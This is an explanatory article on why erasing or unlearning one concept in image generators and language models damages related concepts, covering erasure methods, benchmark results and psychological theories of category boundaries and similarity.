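# Why removing one concept from a neural network damages related concepts

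## What it means to remove a concept from a neural network

An image generator trained to stop drawing cats usually becomes worse at drawing lynxes too. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven methods of removing "cat". All seven lowered the model's average success at drawing a group of related animals that included kittens, lynxes and tigers.

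The cat in this example is the target concept, the one to be removed. The lynx is a neighbor, a concept close to the target by some measure (here, the similarity of the network's internal activations), and the loss on lynxes is collateral damage. Concept erasure means changing a network's internal activity or stored parameters so that nobody can read the target concept out of the network or get the network to produce it. Unlearning is a narrower term for further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest.

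People want to remove concepts for different reasons. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove knowledge that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Privacy is an older motive. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), experts and policymakers have pointed to unlearning since around 2016 as a way to honor the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection law, which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. People also want to remove concepts because of copyright disputes over characters such as Spiderman, or to reduce bias by stopping a classifier from using gender or race.

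Interpretability researchers also remove concepts to test what a network relies on. For example, they might remove information about parts of speech and measure how much worse the network predicts text. If the removal also takes out other information, the drop in performance no longer shows that the network was using parts of speech.

### Representations, feature directions and probes

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A list of *d* numbers is also a vector, a point in *d*-dimensional space. In the networks that Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) edited in *MANCE*, *d* ranged from 768 to 5,376.

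A feature direction is a direction in this space along which the network encodes some property. The standard example comes from word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2013 discovery that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This shared difference acts as a gender direction, and subtracting it from "king" gives a vector close to "queen". It is less clear how far such regularities extend. One widely used set of word vectors solved 75 percent of the analogies in an early test but under 30 percent in a larger one. Some properties also do not lie along a line. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Removal methods rely heavily on feature directions, which are a good approximation for many concepts but not for all.

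Researchers test whether a representation carries a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the representation whether the concept is present. A simple probe computes a weighted sum of the representation's *d* numbers and compares it with a threshold. If a probe predicts well on inputs it has not seen, the concept is decodable at that layer.

The outcome of removing a concept depends on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent. The network had encoded the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, the terms the researchers had tried first.

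A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls something a feature only if its activation predicts the concept and strengthening or suppressing it changes the network's behavior accordingly. The paper defines a concept broadly, as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that can be identified across contexts, including units people have no word for.

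### Four ways to remove a concept

Projection deletes a feature direction from the activations without changing the network's weights. In a made-up network with two-dimensional representations, sentences about men might average (3, 1) and sentences about women (1, 1). Setting the first coordinate to zero makes the averages equal, but also deletes anything else the network encoded there. In general, projection replaces each representation *x* with *x* − (*u*·*x*)*u*, where *u* is a vector of length one pointing from one average to the other. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, all classes have the same average representation. Their method moves each representation along the same line, but chooses the distance that minimizes the overall change. Avitan and colleagues judge success by target leakage (how well a newly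 trained probe still recovers the target concept) and surgicality (how well probes still recover other concepts).

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights through further training. Developers assemble a forget set, examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, examples of what it should keep, and train with a different objective on each. Gandikota and colleagues took 5,000 short passages from a biosecurity collection and trained models to treat them as a novice would rather than an expert. On the retain passages, they trained the models to reproduce their original predictions. They aimed for scores near chance (25 percent) on multiple-choice questions about the hazardous subject, with little loss elsewhere, fluent text and resistance to adversarial prompts. One version of the Llama 3 language model fell from 71.3 to 32.2 percent on hazardous biology and from 63.7 to 61.6 percent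 on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Because MMLU averages over many subjects, its score can hide a larger loss in the few that are closely related to the target.

Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a representation *x* as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*₁, *f*₂, …, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds *x* as approximately *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …, where each *w* is a learned direction. Each dictionary item is called a latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes large *f* values, which keeps most of them at zero (*Putting a Face to Forgetting*, 2026). *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for a concept the network operates on, because a latent may not correspond to one.

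To remove a concept, researchers look for latents that activate when it is present and switch them off. SAeUron, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared, changes only activations, setting the chosen latents to zero while the image generator runs. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) used the dictionary to edit weights instead. They picked out the weight vectors that strongly activate latents for a concept such as Harry Potter, pushed those latents to negative values, rebuilt the vectors and put them back into the model. Anyone who downloads the model therefore also gets the edit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered the edit successful if the model failed open questions about the target, still answered questions on similar and general subjects, wrote coherently, and did not quickly relearn the target.

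Developers often remove a concept from an image generator by redirecting it, so that a prompt for the concept produces a replacement. *UnHype* (2026) gives the example of redirecting "golf ball" to "a sports ball". Most such methods change the model's weights, particularly those that carry information from the text into the picture, but some change only the numerical encoding of the prompt. The choice of replacement affects how much related concepts are damaged. When the *UnHype* experiments redirected erased concepts to an empty prompt instead, images of related things such as golf clubs and putting greens matched their prompts less well. A very close replacement can also damage related concepts. In an experiment from *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025), redirecting "Welsh Springer Spaniel" to "English Springer" erased the breed more thoroughly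 than redirecting it to "dog", but accuracy on adjacent breeds dropped to 61.4 percent.

Researchers judge concept removal in an image generator by what appears in its images. Wang and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on images from prompts that named the target concept and from prompts that only hinted at it, such as a jockey at a racetrack when the target was "horse". They also checked whether the model could still generate closely related concepts and a few unrelated ones.

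### Three goals that are often confused

These methods have different goals, so a result that counts as success for one may be irrelevant to another. The goal may be to make the concept impossible to decode, to stop the model from producing it, or to remove information about it from the model.

A concept is only ever "impossible to decode" for a particular family of classifiers. Projection in the style of Belrose and colleagues defeats every linear probe, but a more flexible probe may still find the concept, so Avitan and colleagues keep retraining a nonlinear probe as they edit and remove what it finds. Even the linear guarantee has limits. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that a later classifier with two possible outputs cannot leak the erased concept, under certain assumptions, but that one with many outputs can leak much of it. Projection also leaves the weights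 unchanged, so switching it off restores whatever the network had learned.

A model that does not produce a concept may still have most of what it learned about it. Developers can filter the model's outputs or train it to refuse, which Bogen and colleagues call suppression, as opposed to removal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", collect evidence that suppressed knowledge often comes back after a paraphrase, a question in another language, a little further training, or even routine compression of the weights. For image generators, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes between methods that steer generation away from a concept and methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it.

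Not knowing is the hardest goal to define. Under a strict standard proposed by Yoon and colleagues, a model has unlearned a forget set if it is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a model trained from scratch on only the retain set. Here the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set, though in practical fine-tuning it is usually just a sample of material worth keeping. The standard is precise because it refers to documents, but it fits concepts badly for the same reason, since retraining without certain documents may not remove the concept. Bogen and colleagues point out that an image generator trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him, because models generalize from their other training data.

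The goals also carry different risks for related concepts. An output filter cannot damage the model's representation of a lynx, although a crude filter may block pictures of lynxes along with those of cats. Editing activations or weights can damage that representation. How much must be removed depends on where the concept ends, which people requesting removal seldom specify. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model told to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also lose the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, and whether forgetting bomb-making includes the chemistry behind it. *RippleBench* (2025), a benchmark for the side effects of such edits, stipulates that a concept is a set of facts and uses a classifier to label every fact as inside or outside it. A trained network may not contain such a sharp boundary.

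### Why neighbors might suffer

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why removing one concept damages related ones. The first is that concepts overlap, both in the human mind, where things can belong to a category to a degree, and in networks, where similar concepts share the same units. The second is crowding. A network encodes more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so the directions for different features cannot all be perpendicular. The third is correlated data. Concepts that regularly occur together in training, such as gender and profession, become statistically tied, so removing one also removes information about the other. The fourth is that removal methods are imprecise and alter far more of the network than the target requires, so better tools could avoid damaging related concepts.

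## What happens to neighboring concepts when one is removed

The four explanations lead to different predictions about which concepts are damaged and how badly. To measure the damage, researchers remove a concept, test the model on many others, and compare the scores with those of the original model.

### Removing 25 concepts one at a time

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) introduces NetFive, a test set of 25 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The categories form five groups: dog breeds, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has an anchor, such as the English springer, and four neighbors that an image classifier tends to confuse with it. When the image generator Stable Diffusion produced 500 pictures of English springers, the classifier's top ten predictions included "Clumber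 spaniel" for 315 of them but "Border collie" for only 39. The equipment group is much looser. "Projector" was among the top ten predictions for only 9 of 500 pictures of its anchor, the cassette player.

The researchers removed each concept in turn by redirecting it to an empty prompt, then generated 500 images of every concept in the set. A concept's score is the percentage of its images for which the classifier names it among its five best guesses. The damage that removing A does to B is the drop in B's score:

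Δ(A, B) = (score of B before removing A) − (score of B after removing A)

Calculating Δ for every pair gives a 25-by-25 matrix of damage. Most of the large values lie within the five groups. Removing "English springer" brought that breed's score to zero and sharply lowered the scores of the other dogs, while nearly all the vehicles, instruments and buildings kept theirs. Removing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns and nudity, which belong to none of the groups, did little damage to most of the 25 concepts. Damage was similarly local in a later version of Stable Diffusion, and with each of the replacement concepts the researchers tried.

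The oboe and the bell cote (a small rooftop structure that holds bells) did not fit the pattern. The model drew them worse whatever concept the researchers removed, even a dog breed. The original model had already drawn both poorly, scoring about 60 to 80 percent on them and close to 100 percent on most of the others. In the later version of Stable Diffusion, the two poorly drawn and easily damaged concepts were the bell cote and the projector. How easily a concept is damaged therefore seems to depend on how well a particular model draws it, not on the object itself.

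Some of this fragility may come from the scoring, which counts a concept as recognized if it is among the classifier's five best guesses. Images of an easily recognized concept can get noticeably worse and still pass, while a concept already near the cutoff fails after a slight change. Bui and colleagues also tried a stricter score that counts only the classifier's first guess. On that score, the oboe lost more than 30 points in every case, and the line between related and unrelated concepts was less sharp. Confidence scores also showed weak effects on concepts outside the target's group, so "local" describes only the strong damage.

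Removing A can also hurt B more than removing B hurts A, so the matrix is asymmetric. An ordinary distance cannot explain this on its own, because it is the same in both directions. (The psychologist Amos Tversky described a similar asymmetry in how people judge similarity.) Some of the asymmetry occurs because some concepts are more fragile than others. For example, removing "English springer" damages bell cotes, but removing "bell cote" does little to English springers. Chance accounts for a little more, since a score based on 500 images can easily be off by two percentage points. The asymmetry needs a separate explanation only to the extent that it also occurs between concepts that the model draws well.

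In the conference talk *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Bui (2025) formalized locality as the rule that if concept B is at least as close to the removed concept as concept C is, the removal damages B at least as much as C. This rule is too strong, because removing "dog" damages "bell cote" more than "church", even though "bell cote" is no closer to "dog" than "church" is.

Damage also spreads further when developers remove several concepts at once. In another experiment, Bui and colleagues took ten ImageNet categories with little in common, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. They removed five at a time and tested the other five. With ESD, which fine-tunes the generator to steer its images away from a concept, the average score of the remaining five fell from 97.6 to 56.1 percent.

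They then used ESD to remove all 25 NetFive concepts together. Furniture fell from 96.8 to 64.6 percent, although none of the 25 concepts was furniture. Non-target instruments, such as organs and guitars, fell from 98.8 to 33.4 percent. Chihuahuas, foxes, hyenas and other doglike animals fell only from 100 to 94.4 percent, even though five dog breeds were among the targets. After a mass removal, then, a concept's similarity to a target does not reliably predict how much it will be damaged.

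### Removing "cat" with different methods

NetFive shows where the damage occurs but provides less information about how it varies between removal methods. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) compares five methods on EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. The benchmark covers four kinds of relation between a target and its neighbors: visual similarity (cat and tiger), similar artistic styles (Monet and Pissarro), membership in a broader category (goldfish and guppy), and pairing (lock and key). A language model helped generate the related concepts, and people then discarded those that image generators drew poorly. This probably excluded many of the fragile concepts that stood out in NetFive.

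For each concept, the researchers had a language model write more than ten prompts, then generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check what the images showed. The table gives the share of images that CLIP matched to the concept in the prompt, before and after they removed "cat".

| Method | Cat | Kitten | Lynx | Tiger | Panther | House |
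|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| ESD | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| UCE | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Receler | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| MACE | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

UCE calculates new values for the weights through which the prompt influences the image, without further training. Receler inserts small "eraser" layers and trains them against prompts designed to bring the concept back. MACE combines a calculated edit with small trained modules.

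The lynx score falls from 0.94 to 0.75 with ESD, a relative loss of 20 percent. The loss is 27 percent with UCE and 87 percent with Receler. Each score is based on little more than a hundred images, so the gap between ESD and UCE could be chance, but the gap between either of them and Receler is too large to be. None of the methods affects houses. Tigers, which the original model drew more reliably than lynxes or panthers, lose less than either with every method, as one would expect if weaker concepts are more fragile.

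The methods also removed different amounts of "cat". UCE still produced a recognizable cat in 47 percent of images and Receler in only 5 percent, so the greater damage from Receler might simply result from more thorough removal. MACE seems to offer a fairer comparison. It suppressed "cat" almost as fully as Receler did (7 percent against 5) and still kept lynxes at 69 percent. But it also left kittens at 31 percent, where Receler left almost none. It is debatable which related concepts should disappear with the target. EraseBench treats kittens as part of "cat", whereas Wang and colleagues count them as neighbors. If kittens are cats, MACE removed less of the concept than its score on the word "cat" suggests.

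A larger comparison by Wang and colleagues found that methods that remove a concept about equally well can differ greatly in how much they damage its neighbors. They tested 13 methods on five targets (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle) and chose neighbors by the similarity of the model's internal activations. With two of the methods, RECE and STEREO, the targets still appeared in less than 1 percent of images from direct prompts, and in 3.0 and 3.5 percent of images from indirect prompts, which only hint at the target. Yet RECE kept 56.1 percent of the original model's score on neighbors, while STEREO kept only 18.0 percent.

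None of the 13 methods suppressed the target in more than 90 percent of direct-prompt images while keeping more than 80 percent of the neighbors' score. UCE kept the most of the neighbors' score (88.6 percent) but suppressed the target in only 80.6 percent of images.

A method can also damage neighbors without removing much of the target. SAeUron, the sparse autoencoder method, kept on average only 59.0 percent of the neighbors' score, yet 27.6 percent of images from indirect prompts still showed the target. When Amara and colleagues used ESD to remove "seal", the share of images recognized as seals rose from 0.53 to 0.68, while sea lions fell from 0.94 to 0.62 and walruses from 0.77 to 0.52. The rise may mean little, because the low starting score suggests that CLIP often gave pictures of seals some other label. The losses on sea lions and walruses are harder to dismiss, and they suggest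 that damage to neighbors is not only a side effect of successful removal.

EraseBench also shows that removing a concept can damage others that don't look like it. Removing "lock" lowered the score for "key" from 0.98 to 0.83 with UCE, 0.59 with ESD and 0.30 with Receler. Locks and keys look different, but they often appear together in pictures and text. Artists with a style similar to the target artist's were especially vulnerable. Their average score fell from 69.0 percent to 22.8 percent with Receler, and to 61.0 percent even with UCE.

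These scores probably understate the damage, because a classifier can recognize a tiger with a misshapen leg. Amara and colleagues asked 11 people to compare 50 pairs of images of concepts that should have survived. One image in each pair came from the original model and the other from a model edited with UCE. People tended to prefer the original model's images for their overall quality and lack of distortion, even though UCE had harmed recognition the least. When UCE removed "cat", an automatic rating of image quality, where higher means fewer visible flaws, fell from 87.7 to 72.4.

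One remedy is to specify which neighboring concepts the method should preserve. When Amara and colleagues removed "cat" and added concepts such as tigers and panthers to the retain set, the model drew those animals better. But some distortions remained, and as the researchers added more related animals, cats began to reappear in the model's images.

A list of protected concepts can change the results so much that ranking methods without mentioning it is misleading. UCE was the gentlest method in both these comparisons, but in the experiment with ten unlike categories it kept only 49.5 percent on the five categories that should have survived, less than ESD did. In results from Bui's talk, UCE kept 96.0 percent when it was given in advance a list of the concepts to preserve.

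### Ripple curves in language models

Image experiments usually compare a handful of neighbors with a few unrelated concepts. *RippleBench* instead measures damage to a language model at hundreds of distances from the target. Let θ be the original model, θ′ the model after unlearning, and *U*(θ, *c*) the accuracy of θ on questions about topic *c*. Let *d*(*c*, *c*′) be the distance between two topics. The ripple curve for a target *c* is

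*R*(*x*) = average of *U*(θ, *c*′) − *U*(θ′, *c*′) over all topics *c*′ with *d*(*c*, *c*′) = *x*

For example, if the original model answers 80 percent of questions correctly on topics at distance 10 and the unlearned model answers 65 percent, the curve has a height of 15 points at *x* = 10. A perfectly precise removal would give a tall spike at the target and zero everywhere else. The definition works with any measure of distance, including asymmetric ones.

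The targets came from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could help someone make weapons. A language model condensed the test's 1,273 questions into 584 topics, such as anthrax. For each topic, the researchers retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text). They then had a language model write five questions about each article. After removing duplicates, they had 352,961 questions.

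Distance was measured either by embedding similarity or by an article's rank in the list. For the topic "Influenza B virus", the first ten or so articles include other flu viruses. Rhinoviruses appear between ranks 50 and 100, herd immunity between 250 and 500, and by rank 500 the articles have nothing to do with flu. People broadly agreed with this ordering. Given one article from the top ten and one from far down the list, they picked the closer one 85 to 97 percent of the time. When both articles were distant, people did no better than chance.

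The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. With all eight, accuracy dropped most near the target topics, and with nearly all of them it recovered farther away from them. The recovery was smooth for ELM, a method from Gandikota and colleagues that trains a model to respond as a novice would. Two other methods, GradDiff and TAR, caused steep losses at every distance. GradDiff trains a model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set, and TAR also tries to make the unlearning hard to reverse. Earlier tests of the same unlearned models had found little loss on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

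Some of the damage that these curves show at long range is really damage near a different target. The models had unlearned hazardous biology as a whole, not one topic at a time, so an article far from one topic may be close to another. The benchmark counts such an article at each of its distances from the topics, and the average question appears at nearly eight. This overlap can't explain the differences between methods, because all the methods were tested on the same questions.

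*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) avoids the problem by unlearning one small set of passages at a time. The study sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and applied three unlearning methods to two language models. Its main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text.

The average damage shrank with distance for every combination of model and method. With gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.80 times on others from the same subject area, and 2.42 times on other subjects. With the other two methods, perplexity rose to at most 1.65 times its original value, even on the forgotten passages. Performance fell more in some subject areas than in others regardless of what the model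 forgot, much as it did for oboes and bell cotes.

Su and colleagues also tested whether the model trained with gradient ascent had lost facts as well as fluency. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forgotten passages, 3.6 for the same subject area and 2.9 for other subjects. Outside the forgotten passages, how closely a question's subject was related to them made little difference to the drop in accuracy.

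*RippleBench* found a similar drop-off right next to the target. Models did very badly on the original WMDP-Bio questions but much better on new questions about the same or closely related topics. The paper calls this the "bomb-next-door" gap, and suggests that unlearning suppresses particular wordings and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. That is plausible, but the new questions, which a language model wrote from Wikipedia, may simply be easier. The correct answer is C for 44 percent of them, so a model that always chose C would score 44 percent instead of the 25 percent expected by chance. The paper's human study found that the quality of the new questions didn't vary with distance from the target, but this doesn't show that they are as hard as the original ones. The gap is also smaller when distance means similarity of embeddings instead of rank.

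The shape of a ripple curve seems to depend more on the unlearning method than on the model. ELM produced nearly identical curves on models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi), with similar losses near the target and a similar rate of recovery. There is less evidence for other methods. The researchers repeated the test with RMU, which disrupts a model's representations of hazardous text, on only one of the additional models, Zephyr.

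Image generators do not show the same consistency. Wang and colleagues used ESD to remove "cat", "dog" and "castle" from two newer models. On SDXL, the neighbors kept between 77 and 91 percent of their original score. On FLUX, which has a different architecture, they kept only 36 to 41 percent, while unrelated concepts kept at least 95 percent. The curves of the four language models may match so closely because those models are much more alike in design than SDXL and FLUX are.

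The curve also changes during training. Accuracy near the target fell steadily with RMU, but with ELM it fell sharply and then partly recovered. Two developers who use the same method can therefore cause different patterns of damage if they stop at different points.

### What an explanation has to account for

An explanation of collateral damage has to fit five observations, some better established than others:

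- Damage is greatest near the target, whether researchers define "near" by a classifier's confusions, text embeddings or internal activations. It fades gradually and has no clear outer edge.
- Removing A can hurt B more than removing B hurts A. The evidence comes mainly from NetFive, and fragile concepts explain part of it.
- Concepts that a model handled poorly to begin with can suffer even when they have nothing to do with the target.
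- Methods that remove a target equally well can do very different amounts of damage to its neighbors.
- Neighbors can suffer while much of the target survives, so damage is not simply the price of complete removal.

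## The view that concepts overlap and have no sharp edges

If damage fades with distance from the target concept, the target may have no sharp boundary with its neighbors. Psychologists have debated since the 1970s whether human concepts have sharp boundaries. Their experiments led to the main theories of what it means for two concepts to overlap, and those theories predict different kinds of damage. However, the experiments cannot show how a neural network stores "cat".

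According to the older, classical view, a concept is a definition made up of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership. A grandmother, for example, is anyone who is female and a parent of a parent. Everyone either meets both conditions or doesn't, so no one is partly a grandmother.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that the things a word refers to need not all share a feature. They may be linked only by what he called family resemblance. If four things have the features AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares a feature with the next, but no feature belongs to all four.

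### Typical members share more features

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested this idea on six everyday categories, such as furniture, vehicles and fruit. They had 400 students list the attributes of 20 members of each category. In four categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two, none did. Even an attribute shared by all members could fail to define the category, since "you eat it" is true of all fruit but also of bread.

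The researchers then gave each attribute one point for every member of the category that had it, and totaled the points of each item's attributes. Items with high totals were the ones that other students had rated as good examples of the category, a rating called typicality. The rank correlation between typicality and the totals ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included skates and elevators, had two. Rosch and Mervis suggested that people feel sure a definition exists because they think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

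Typical members of a category also share fewer attributes with similar categories. The more typical a picture of a chair was, the fewer attributes it shared with sofas, stools and cushions (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation for cars, compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, was −0.86.

Correlations in natural categories cannot establish causation, so Rosch and Mervis also invented categories made of letter strings. One consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. No letter occurs in all six, but the middle strings share more letters with the rest than the end ones do. People made about half as many errors on the two middle strings as on the two end ones (2.8 against 5.5), recognized them faster and ranked them as better examples. In another experiment, strings in a category were equally similar to one another but shared different numbers of letters with another category.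 Errors rose from 7.1 for the strings with the least overlap to 12.6 for those with the most.

If a network's concepts have a similar structure, removing one should be most likely to impair recognition of atypical members of neighboring categories. For example, removing "truck" would impair recognition of a boxy car that looks like a van more than recognition of an ordinary sedan.

### Where people draw the line

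A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is clearly a bird. Differences in typicality therefore don't establish graded membership, where something belongs to a category only to a degree. To test for graded membership, researchers need to ask about membership directly.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to make yes-or-no decisions about 540 pairs, such as "apple–fruit", and repeated the test in a second session. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. They disagreed about bookends, and they often changed their own answers on such borderline items. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, puts the rate of changed answers at up to 25 percent. Ignorance explains some of these cases (few people know what a euglena is), but people also disagreed about whether a woman is an animal.

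Adding a middle option for unclear cases did not make people's answers more consistent when Hampton and a student tested it. One group could answer "definitely yes", "possibly" or "definitely no". A week later, 73 percent of their answers were the same, compared with 83 percent in a group that could only answer yes or no. When the researchers merged "possibly" with either of the other options, consistency was 84 percent, so the line around "definitely" was about as unstable as the line between yes and no. A developer who sets aside kittens and wildcats as a buffer between what a model should forget and what it should keep would face the same difficulty, because the edges of the buffer may be no easier to place than a single dividing line.

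Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, explains both typicality and membership by similarity to a prototype, an abstract summary of what the members of a category are usually like. Let *S* be an item's similarity to the prototype. Typicality keeps rising as *S* rises. Membership, *M*, is 0 below a lower limit *L*, 1 above an upper limit *H*, and follows an S-shaped curve in between:

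*M* = 2[(*S* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*)]² from *L* up to the midpoint

*M* = 1 − 2[(*H* − *S*)/(*H* − *L*)]² from the midpoint up to *H*

Suppose *L* is 4 and *H* is 8. An item with a similarity of 5 then belongs to the category to degree 0.125, one at 6 to degree 0.5, and one at 7 to degree 0.875. A penguin at 8.5 and a robin at 9.5 are both fully birds, although the robin is more typical. This is the threshold model. The limits *L* and *H* are imprecise because people place the threshold differently on different occasions.

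The model implies that an item's typicality should predict how often people say it belongs to a category. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, tested this with McCloskey and Glucksberg's data on 482 items. Typicality accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in the proportion of yes answers. Easy cases, such as whether a car is an animal, explain part of this fit. But among the 324 items on which people were divided, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was still 0.85.

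However, people called whales fish less often than their typicality predicted, and called tomatoes fruit more often. Whales look like fish and tomatoes don't look much like other fruit, so appearance seems to have influenced typicality ratings more than membership decisions.

The value of *M* is also hard to interpret. If 60 percent of people call chess a sport, each person may be unsure, or 60 percent may be sure that it is and the rest sure that it isn't. McCloskey and Glucksberg's results suggest a mixture of the two, since people sometimes contradicted their own earlier answers but disagreed with other people's answers more often.

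### Three models of similarity

The threshold model works with any measure of similarity, but the choice of measure affects the damage it predicts. Similarity could depend on shared features, stored examples or distance in a space.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats each object as a set of features. If *a* has the features *A* and *b* has the features *B*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

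*S*(*a*, *b*) = *θf*(*A* ∩ *B*) − *αf*(*A* − *B*) − *βf*(*B* − *A*)

In this formula, called the contrast model, *A* ∩ *B* is the set of features that both objects have, *A* − *B* is the set that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* is the set that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and *θ*, *α* and *β* are weights of zero or more.

Tversky proposed his feature-based model of similarity because similarity judgments do not behave like distances. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if *a* is close to *b* and *b* is close to *c*, then *a* cannot be very far from *c*. Yet Jamaica resembled Cuba in location and Cuba resembled Russia in politics, while Jamaica and Russia had little in common.

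The contrast model allows asymmetry because it can give different weights to the two objects' distinctive features. Subtracting one direction from the other gives

*S*(*a*, *b*) − *S*(*b*, *a*) = (*α* − *β*)[*f*(*B* − *A*) − *f*(*A* − *B*)]

In a comparison, people attend more to the object they are asked about, so *α* is larger than *β*. Suppose the features shared by North Korea and China have a total prominence of 10, while North Korea's distinctive features total 2 and China's total 6. With *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 10 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 7.2, while China's similarity to North Korea is 10 − 4.8 − 0.4 = 4.8. The asymmetry disappears if the weights are equal or if both countries have equally prominent distinctive features.

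Exemplar models do without a summary of the category. In the version that Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978, and that Robert Nosofsky later developed, people store individual examples and compare each new item with all of them. Similarity falls exponentially with distance:

*s* = *e*^(−*cd*)

where *d* is the distance between the new item and a stored example, and *c* determines how fast similarity falls. The probability of calling the item a cat is its total similarity to the stored cats, divided by its total similarity to all stored examples. With *c* = 1, an example at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 4 has a weight of 0.02. Near examples dominate, but no distance brings the weight to exactly zero. The model stores no boundary, so any line between two categories is a by-product of the examples.

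The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors models concepts as regions of a "conceptual space" whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. Each concept has a prototype at some point in the space, and every other point belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype. If distance is measured in a straight line, each region is convex, which means that anything between two members of a concept is also a member.

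In theory, the borders between these regions are sharp, but they blur if the prototypes vary a little from person to person or from one occasion to the next. That fits an older finding that people agree more on the best example of red than on where red turns into orange. But Tversky's objections apply to this model because it relies on distances. Hampton also notes in *Concepts as Prototypes* that a later comparison found that a non-spatial model fit some kinds of concepts better.

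### What deleting "cat" would do to "lynx"

The predictions below are extrapolations from these models, not published results, and the numbers are invented. The models were not designed to predict what happens when a concept is deleted.

Suppose first that concepts are sets of features, and that "cat" has ten equally prominent features, "lynx" has six, and they share four, such as whiskers and retractable claws. Deleting all ten features of "cat" removes four of the six features of "lynx", or 67 percent. Deleting "lynx" removes four of the ten features of "cat", or 40 percent. The damage is asymmetric, as it was for some pairs of concepts in NetFive, and the concept with fewer features loses a larger share of them.

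A developer could preserve "lynx" by deleting only the six features that belong to "cat" alone, but the model would then still have the whiskers and claws, which are part of "cat". A shared feature can't be deleted for one animal and kept for the other. If a network works this way, deleting all of "cat" should remove the features that "lynx" shares with it but leave the lynx's own, such as its ear tufts.

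The prediction is different if the network stores examples. Suppose it has stored 100 cats and two lynxes, and estimates what a lynx's paw looks like by averaging over all its examples, weighted by similarity. Each lynx has a weight of 0.9, and each cat, at distance 4, has a weight of about 0.018. The two lynxes contribute 1.8 and so do the 100 cats, so deleting the cats removes half the evidence about the lynx's paw. If the network had stored 200 lynxes, the cats would have supplied only 1 percent of the evidence, and deleting them would have had little effect.

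However, the network would get better at recognizing lynxes. If a picture's total similarity is 3 to the lynxes and 1 to the cats, the network has a 75 percent chance of calling it a lynx. Without the cats, and with nothing else similar in memory, the chance is 100 percent. The network would also label pictures of cats as lynxes.

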